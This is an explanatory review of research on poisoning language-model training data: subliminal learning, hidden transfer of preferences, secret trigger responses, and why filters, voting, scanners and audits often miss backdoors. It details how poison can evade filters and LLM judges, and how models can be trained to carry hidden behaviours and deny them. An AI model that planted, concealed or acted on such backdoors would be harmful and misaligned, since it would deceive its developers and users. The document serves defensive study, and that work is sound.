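Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and, with that instruction in place, have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student never receives the instruction, and its training data doesn't mention animals, yet it often names the cat as its favourite. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in a small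 open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned students on the same 25,800 lists in different ways. One student named the cat 87% of the time and another only 3%. The 3% came from ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The 87% came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that freezes the original weights *W*₀ and learns a small correction,

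*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices. Their width, called the rank, limits how many independent changes the correction can make. The student that reached 87% had a rank of one.

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their experiments it disappeared under full fine-tuning, and it usually faded when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instructions it had trained on, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues later corrected part of this, finding that full fine-tuning could also pass on the habit but needed orders of magnitude more lists than LoRA. Adding new lists helped more than repeating old ones.

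Behaviors that appear only under certain conditions can spread this way too, as well as simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teachers' number lists, along with the probabilities the teachers gave to each possible next number, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on others. Those probabilities carry much more information than the numbers alone. When the team used only the numbers, they needed 4.5 million lists, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. They present the result as proof that such transfer is possible and do not estimate how likely it is in commercial training.

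Even simple habits usually take a lot of data to pass on. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use tens of thousands of generated examples. The need for a shared base model is an even bigger obstacle for an outsider, who can't publish number lists today that were generated by a copy of a model whose pretraining hasn't begun. The risk is more realistic for a developer who trains new models on text from its own older ones, because a hidden habit could pass from one to the next without an attacker.

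### Why the examples look innocent

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) explain how unrelated examples can add up to a habit. Let *s* be an instruction such as "you love owls", *p* a user's prompt and *r* a response. They start from the observation that a model's log-probabilities have an approximately linear structure,

log Pr(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ *φ*(*s*) · *ψ*(*p*, *r*),

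where *φ* and *ψ* turn text into long lists of numbers. Adding the instruction therefore changes the log-probability of a response by about

(*φ*(*s*) − *φ*(∅)) · *ψ*(*p*, *r*),

where ∅ means no instruction. Call this number the example's tilt. Nearly every example tilts slightly towards or away from loving owls, whatever its subject. A teacher that loves owls tends to write responses that its instruction has made more likely, so they tilt towards owls on average, and training adds the tilts together.

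Suppose, for illustration, that the tilt of clean documents follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that poisoned documents differ only in having a mean of 0.05. If a document were equally likely to be clean or poisoned, a reader who measured its tilt perfectly could identify it correctly only 51% of the time. But the average tilt of 10,000 clean documents has a standard error of 0.01. If all 10,000 were poisoned, their average would be about five standard errors above the clean mean, which is very strong evidence of poisoning.

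Only someone who tests for the right bias will find that evidence. A developer who suspects a supplier favours a certain politician could test for that preference, but there are as many possible biases as there are instructions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes work on putting such hidden effects into words, which might reduce the guessing.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested their explanation without writing any poisoned text. They searched an ordinary preference dataset and selected examples that tilted slightly towards a chosen behaviour. According to lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), the researchers first removed anything directly related to that behaviour. In one test, a model trained on English examples began answering in Spanish. Other selections made models prefer a particular animal or take on the character of an evil ruler, and the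 effect carried over to other model families.

Every document in such a dataset can be genuine, so a search for forgeries will find nothing. The attack only works if the attacker chooses which examples the developer receives. A company that sells fine-tuning data can do that, but someone who only runs a website can't remove other people's pages from a crawl.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the cause inside the models. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector. The vector affects what the model says about cats and also which numbers it picks, in ways peculiar to that model. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar vector, and so the same love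 of cats. Another model represents this preference in a different direction, so training it on the numbers transfers little of the preference.

To test this, they removed the vector from a teacher while it wrote its lists, and its students no longer picked up the habit. Replacing the corresponding part of a trained student's activity removed more than half of the behaviour. Across 16 animals, the more strongly a vector made the original model favour an animal, the more that preference tended to pass to students (a correlation of 0.75). Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer at all.

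A single vector doesn't fully explain what a student model learns from a teacher's unrelated answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, and training a student on the teacher's unrelated answers raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best vector they could construct reached 48.8%. It failed completely on counts above the range it had been fitted to, whereas the student got 11.1% of those right.

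### Filters that know about the attack

*Phantom Transfer* comes closer to a practical attack, because the training data consists of ordinary instructions and answers, and the model that writes the answers doesn't have to be related to the model trained on them. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model answer general questions briefly while favouring one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They discarded answers in which their checks found any reference to the target or sign of favour. They then fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked them roughly 50 versions of a question about their favourites. These models usually named the target far more often than models trained on clean answers did.

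The team tested two main filters, one that looked for unusual word frequencies and one that used a language model as a judge. Each had a basic version and a version designed with full knowledge of the attack. No version caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The basic versions also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean answers, so they were no more likely to flag a poisoned answer than a clean one.

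These filters could catch cruder poison. Both found every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset. The informed judge also caught all the poison in two datasets that change a model's character through seemingly harmless facts, but the word-counting filter found none of the poison in one of them.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after four treatments of the training data. Removing a random tenth of the answers is the comparison.

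| Target | Random tenth removed | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Paraphrasing weakened the effect in three of these four cases, and in all four with the larger GPT-4.1, but never eliminated it. The classifier stopped only the Stalin attack, even though it was trained on real examples of all four kinds of poison. When sorting single answers into five categories (clean or one of the four targets), it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Four methods that search for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the text also failed.

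The judge did poorly partly because of how the experiment was designed. Before testing any defence, the researchers gave GPT-5.1-mini a description of the attack and used it to remove suspicious answers. They then used the same model as the judge in the defence, so the 5.8% measures what a judge finds after a similar judge has already removed what it could detect. A judge that works differently might find more. The test is still relevant because a real attacker could also screen poison in advance. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

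Later work also casts doubt on how well the poison was hidden. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up studies found subtle traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify by reading the data. For example, some answers that the judge had removed from the pro-British dataset used British vocabulary. In a comment under *Subliminal learning across models*, an earlier post about the attack, one of its writers reports that Claude, when shown such datasets and told only that they might be poisoned, named the target in one case out of three.

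These findings are compatible with the low recall on single answers. A slight preference for British words could be fairly clear across several hundred answers even if it is invisible in a single short one. If so, developers might catch more poisoned text by giving a model large batches from one source and asking what the texts have in common.

The attack would be much harder to carry out through the open web. Draganov and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. They poisoned the entire dataset in their main experiments and half of it when they planted a backdoor with a trigger. Success depended on the poison rate, with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 having about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Both are rates of 40%, which in the Olmo 3 mix would be about 1.5 billion documents.

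The invented example of tilt suggests why small amounts of poison might fail. Ten thousand poisoned documents with an average tilt of 0.05 have a total tilt of 500. Among a billion clean documents, chance variation in the total tilt has a standard deviation of about 31,600. Nobody could detect the poison from the total, but it would probably have no noticeable effect on the model either. This kind of poison is more dangerous when one source supplies a large share of a dataset, as when a developer fine-tunes on answers from another company's model.

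### A response that appears in no document

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden response with a small amount of poison in pretraining. They wanted to help dataset owners find out whether someone had trained a model on their data. They chose a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and taught models to connect them without putting either in the training text.

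The method exploits the same effect that lets clean post-training data weaken or strengthen a backdoor without containing its trigger. The team used their own model to search for texts whose gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient from the secret prompt and response. Training on those texts changed the weights in almost the same way as training on the secret prompt and response would have.

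The researchers trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 billion or 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which were poisoned. They tested each model by giving it the secret prompt and checking whether the tokens of the secret response were among its most likely predictions. If a model hasn't trained on the poison, a given token has about a one in 2,500 chance of being among its top 20 predictions. In the largest model, the matches were so frequent that the probability of getting them by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on ordinary benchmarks did not change significantly.

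Searching the training data for the secret prompt or response would have found nothing. The poison was still easy to remove, because the texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Deduplication would also have removed many of them, because the team had put copies of the same texts into the training set.

An attacker would also need to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens, and have enough computing power to train a similar model. Poison made with a model of one size worked on the other sizes, and larger models were more sensitive to it. But the researchers did not test whether the secret survives post-training, and they checked only whether the right tokens were among the likely ones, which is a weaker test than getting a model to output them.

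### The case against a perfect filter

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can catch every backdoor without assuming something about the attack or about clean data.

Suppose a collection of photographs includes some cats in hats, and a classifier trained on it becomes more likely to label an image "cat" whenever it contains a hat. The photographers may have dressed up their cats, or an attacker may have added the hats to create a backdoor. If the files could be identical in both cases, a detector that examines only the files must give the same result for both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

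The researchers pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The labels remained correct and the pictures looked fairly natural, but a classifier trained on them became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The researchers also found that a trigger can arise without an attacker, since adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on the original dataset answer "tennis ball".

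Existing defences avoid the problem by making assumptions. Some assume that poisoned examples can be told apart from clean ones by the model's internal activity, or that the trigger is small. Others assume that poisoned examples don't improve performance on clean ones. Defences based on voting assume that a model can be accurate without relying on rare features. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that accurate image classifiers often do rely on them, so a voting defence that keeps the model accurate can guarantee protection against only small amounts of poison.

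The argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out useful filters. It applies to detectors built without any information about what natural data looks like, whereas a text filter can use knowledge of language and the world. The experiments also involved only image classifiers.

When a behaviour is clearly harmful, developers don't need to know why the documents that taught it were written. If documents written without malice taught an agent to delete files whenever it read a certain phrase, developers would want to remove them just as much as if an attacker had written them. Intent matters more when the behaviour could be legitimate, such as praising a company. Sincere admirers and paid writers can produce identical reviews, and a developer who deleted all the praise would lose the honest opinions too. The text alone may not show which reviews were paid for, though a record of who published them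 and when might help.

### The constraints on an attacker

Khaddaj and colleagues also offer a way to detect backdoors, based on the fact that a backdoor has to work. Let *g*(*k*) be how strongly a model shows the backdoor, on average, when *k* of its training examples contain the trigger. They define the trigger's strength as the effect of one more example,

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

Adding up these steps for *p* poisoned examples gives the total effect, *g*(*p*) − *g*(0), so the average strength is

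(*g*(*p*) − *g*(0))/*p*.

If 250 documents raise an attack's success rate from zero to 90%, each adds an average of 0.36 percentage points. An attacker who can place only a few documents needs each one to have an unusually large effect. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to design a defence to catch the weaker one instead.

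They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, by training 100,000 classifiers on random subsets and estimating how much each image affected the others' results. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of images, or 20% in one test. Across eight attacks, the removal raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

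The same procedure would be too expensive for a large language model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their larger Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million. If each run used half the data and cost half as much, 100,000 runs would cost about $140 billion. Developers would need much smaller models or a cheaper way to estimate each document's effect.

Attackers can also spread an effect over many weak examples. If 50,000 answers together produce a success rate of 66%, each contributes only about 0.001 percentage points, and a search for strong features would probably miss them. But the attacker then has to supply a large part of the dataset, which is difficult on the web and might make the attacker easier to identify. An outsider also has to write the poison months before the model exists, without knowing how the developer will filter the data, and can't check whether an attempt worked.

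The table compares how conspicuous different kinds of poison are with how much of the training data they made up.

| Attack | Appearance of a single document | Share of training data | Stage tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Contains gibberish | 0.00016% of tokens in the largest model | Pretraining |
| Secret response (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Jumble of words | Less than 0.005% of tokens | Pretraining |
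| Preference passed through numbers (Feng and colleagues) | List of numbers | All examples | Fine-tuning |
| Preference passed through short answers (*Phantom Transfer*) | Ordinary answer | Usually all examples | Fine-tuning |
| Preference for a company (Graf and colleagues) | Slanted claim, in some cases in ordinary prose | 0.001–0.1% of tokens | Pretraining |

Slanted or false claims are the best option for an outsider who wants to avoid detection, because they can look like normal prose and often survive rewriting. However, their effect on small models was modest, and fine-tuning removed much of it. A filter would have to check whether the claims are true, since they are in plain view and there is no hidden signal to find, and for the hotel owner's pages that could mean calling the other hotels.

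## Protections that do not depend on reading the data

Developers can check where a page came from and limit how much it affects the model, even if they can't judge the writer's motives from the page itself. Auditors can also look for a backdoor in a finished model without seeing its training data.

### Checking that data has not changed

Content hashes protect against the attack in which someone buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures on it. The maintainers publish each picture's hash, a fingerprint of the file, with its address, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. Checking a hash takes little computation, and the amount per file stays the same as the dataset grows.

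The check only works if people run it. Two of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one used them.

Checking hashes also rejects harmless changes. If a website resizes a picture, its hash changes, just as it would if an attacker swapped the file. Carlini and colleagues had original copies of 3.3 million pictures from 2018 and downloaded them again in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched, so a user who enforced the hashes would have lost 62% of the pictures still available. A perceptual hash, which gives similar values for pictures that look alike, would keep more of them, but attackers can alter a picture to get past it.

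A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the maintainers collected it. The hotel owner's pages contained the false claim from the start, so they would pass the check.

Wikipedia's snapshots need different remedies, because a malicious edit only has to last until Wikipedia copies the article. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes, but slower cases bring the average to 2.5 hours. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, attackers couldn't time their edits to the copying, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that about 90% of articles would escape poisoning. Delaying each snapshot's release by a day would let volunteers catch 90% of bad edits instead of 50%. Both remedies work less well in languages with few moderators, and neither stops false edits that look true.

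The rest of the web is harder to protect. Common Crawl has no moderators and no trusted originals to compare pages against, and a legitimate page may change completely between crawls. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could accept an image and caption only if many different websites carry them. A similar rule for text would force an attacker to control many sites, but it would also discard much of the web's information about small villages, where one page may be the only source for a fact.

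### Choosing sources

Developers can also give trusted sources more weight than anonymous web text, as Hu and colleagues discuss. Suppose a developer keeps only one in four documents from unfamiliar sites. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set must then get 1,000 past the filters. This helps against an invented trigger, where the number of poisoned documents matters most. It helps much less against a false claim about a village if the honest pages about it also come from unfamiliar sites. Both *k* and *m* then fall to a quarter of what they were, so *k*/(*k* + *m*) stays the same.

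User comments are easier to handle separately. A developer could remove them when extracting a page's text, or put them in a separate collection with a lower weight. Graf and colleagues found comments on only 3.4% of pages, so removing them would probably discard little text and would block the route they studied. Forums would need another rule, since their users write nearly everything on them.

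The strictest policy is to use only sources that strangers can't edit. It would exclude Wikipedia and so many ordinary websites that little of a corpus like Dolma 3 would remain. The losses would also be uneven. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning by Birhane and colleagues that careless filtering is likely to erase the experiences of marginalised people, many of whom have no established publisher to write for. The policy also gets harder to keep as datasets grow, because trusted publishers produce a limited amount of text.

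### Outvoting the poison

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the voting defence described earlier, which trains many models on separate groups of examples so that each poisoned example can change only one vote. A hash of each example determines which group it joins. Because the hash depends only on that example, adding a poisoned example can't move a clean one to another group.

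Suppose 11 models vote on whether the village's other hotels are open, and the result is 8 to 3 for "open". Each vote that an attacker switches narrows the lead by two. After two switches the result is 6 to 5, still for "open", and only a third reverses it. The developer can guarantee that no two poisoned documents could have changed this answer, whatever they contained. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the guarantee covers

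(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2

poisoned examples, rounded down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the developer first subtracts one vote from the lead.) A question that splits the models 6 to 5 gets no guarantee at all.

More models allow a larger lead, but each one learns from less data. The table shows this for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small labelled images for training. The last column gives the number of added or removed training images that the vote provably withstood on at least half of the test images.

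| Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since the vote was wrong on most images |

Handwritten digits are easier to learn. With 1,200 models trained on about 50 images each, the vote was right 95.9% of the time and withstood 448 poisoned images.

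On a harder task, the loss of accuracy is severe even with a few models. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, a vote of three models 35.9%, and a vote of 16 models 18.3%. Training took less computation than before because they used smaller models for the smaller groups, but 16 models took six to eight times as long to answer.

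In practice, the vote can stop attacks that use more poisoned images than its guarantee covers. Sixteen models can guarantee an answer against at most eight poisoned images. When Wang and Feizi added 32 images with a large, visible trigger, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time against a single model and 22.5% of the time against the vote. With 1,281 poisoned images, the vote made almost no difference against the large trigger but cut the success rate of a tiny trigger from 67.4% to 0.35%. Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned images in each group but leaves the poison rate roughly unchanged, so these results agree with the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number matters.

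Voting can withstand more poison as datasets grow, in line with the lethal dose conjecture of Wang, Levine and Feizi, but it is still poorly suited to large language models. If a developer divided the Olmo 3 mix among 1,000 models, each would get about 5.9 billion tokens, enough for 300 million parameters by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Each model would be about a hundredth the size of the larger Olmo 3 model, yet running all 1,000 would take about nine times as much computation per token. The guarantee would cover at most 500 poisoned documents. Voting would also filter out rare facts along with rare poison. If only ten pages describe the village's summer festival, at most ten models learn about it, and the rest outvote them.

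Generating text creates a further difficulty, because changing one word changes the context for every later word. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes a guarantee that nothing in the answer changes from a guarantee that a particular harmful output can't appear. Suppose 100 models vote on the first word of an answer. Forty choose "Yes", 35 "Certainly" and 25 "Sure", and none chooses the harmful word. Three poisoned examples could change the winner from "Yes" to "Certainly", which does no damage. To make the harmful word win, the attacker needs to switch 26 votes to it, taking enough from both "Yes" and "Certainly" that neither stays ahead.

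Ghitu and Wicker used this second kind of guarantee to certify an agent's choice of tools against an attacker who modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with actual backdoors, voting cut attack success rates from 40–48% to below 6%. However, the work concerns post-training, so if the voters all start from the same pretrained model, they inherit any backdoor it contains. Running the voters is also slow, and fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

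### Inspecting the finished model

The work needed to inspect a model depends on the model's size and the number of tests, so it doesn't increase just because the training set grew. Ordinary malware scanners can't find backdoors. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware in a model file runs code when someone loads the file, whereas a backdoor is part of the weights.

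Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to try to reconstruct the trigger. They give the model only the markers that come before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways, which often makes it reproduce training examples. Software then finds recurring fragments in the output and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger usually makes the answers more predictable and very different from the model's normal ones. It also has little connection to the rest of the prompt inside the model. Finally, they test whether the ten best candidates change the model's behaviour.

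The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made models repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made them write insecure code. An attacker who controls the training could make detection harder by training the model not to respond to near matches. The method also focuses on fixed triggers. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a post about triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year, reports that its methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

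Auditors can also compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those it started from. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a score based on these changes, with a threshold set using clean models. In one test, the score wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the models used to set the threshold. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed the false alarms. A false alarm rate measured on one set of models may therefore be wrong for models trained differently.

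A model's internal activity can also provide clues to a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders for finding backdoors from changes in that activity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used another method and found prompts related to the trigger in two backdoored models made by other people. None of those prompts activated the backdoor, so an auditor would have a lead but would still need to find the trigger.

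Behavioural audits question the model instead. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested such audits on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The best tool had another model write many openings for the target to continue. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents rather than sample conversations. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less, and one meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

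| Method | What the researchers tested | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction, Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 models with a fixed response, 13 clean models | 88% | 0 of 13 |
| Weight comparison after adjustment, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | 50 backdoored models, 6 clean models | 100% | 0 of 6 |
| Audit by chat alone, Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 models with hidden behaviours | 35.5% of audits | No clean models among the 56 |
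| Audit with the best tool, Sheshadri and colleagues | The same 56 models | 58.0% of audits | No clean models among the 56 |

The samples of clean models are too small to show that false alarms are rare. At 95% confidence, zero false alarms out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%, and zero out of six with a rate of up to 39%. The audits may also overstate what an auditor would find in practice, because the agent knew that each model was hiding something and because many of the behaviours appeared in ordinary conversation, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger.

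Two other papers report better results, but from limited tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models in its main test, which excluded six others that did not show their hidden behaviour clearly enough. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a system that checks answers while a model is in use, but the test involved only one backdoored model.

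It is uncertain whether any of these methods would find a backdoor that came from web pages. Bullwinkel and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours by fine-tuning. Comparing weights requires a copy of the model from before the poisoning, and a model poisoned during pretraining has no trained predecessor. The scanner also works only if the model has memorised the poison. Wei and colleagues found that models memorise a given text less well when the corpus is larger, so trigger reconstruction might become less reliable as datasets grow, even if the backdoor still works.

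### Tracing and repair

When an auditor does find a backdoor, the developer can look for the documents that caused it. Searching the corpus for the trigger is cheap, but it finds nothing if the poison never mentions the trigger, as in the secret-response experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues. The developer can then estimate each document's effect with the product

*b* · *d*,

where *b* is the gradient of the backdoor's loss, as in the earlier formula for clean training, and *d* is the gradient of the loss on the document. A large positive value suggests that training on the document strengthened the backdoor. Calculating *d* for every document takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus once, so the cost rises with the dataset unless the developer can narrow the search first.

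The surest repair is to delete the poisoned documents and train again, which would cost about $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3 model. Restarting from a copy of the model saved before the first poisoned document would save little, because if 250 such documents lie at random positions in the training data, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through. A later copy might be safe to use, since 100 poisoned documents never produced a backdoor in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues. Training reaches the 100th about 40% of the way through, so restarting there would save roughly $1.1 million, but nobody has shown that the first 100 would leave no lasting effect. With a voting defence, the developer would need to retrain only the models whose groups contained poison.

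Unlearning takes much less computation. A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to respond normally to it, or disable the parts of the network that produce the behaviour. Both repairs need testing with more than the original trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which proposes removing selected neurons, found that other words could activate the same harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch. The researchers knew the trigger in advance. A developer who doesn't know it has to rely on less direct methods, such as planting and removing a second backdoor, as Huang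 and colleagues did.

### Limits on use and official guidance

Developers can limit the damage from an agent without finding its backdoor, because a harmful command has no effect until it runs. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean data. They suggest giving agents only the permissions they need (least privilege), running them in a sandbox that isolates them from the rest of the computer, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. A travel assistant could search for hotels on its own but need the user's approval to pay. These measures would not stop the assistant from giving false information about a hotel.

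Official guidance recommends several of these protections. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance that covers hash checks on downloaded data, data cleaning, training methods that resist poison, and trigger reconstruction, but it warns that current defences lack strong assurances. In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published more practical advice in *AI Data Security*. They ask organisations to use reliable sources, record where data came from, verify it with hashes, sign approved changes digitally and restrict access. These measures can show who changed a file, but not whether a page was already poisoned when a crawler first collected it.

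Article 15 of the EU AI Act goes further by legally requiring high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It doesn't prescribe a technique or specify how much poisoning a system must withstand, and an ordinary travel assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a non-binding review of evidence by an international group of experts, supports defence in depth, which means combining safeguards so that one can still work when another fails.
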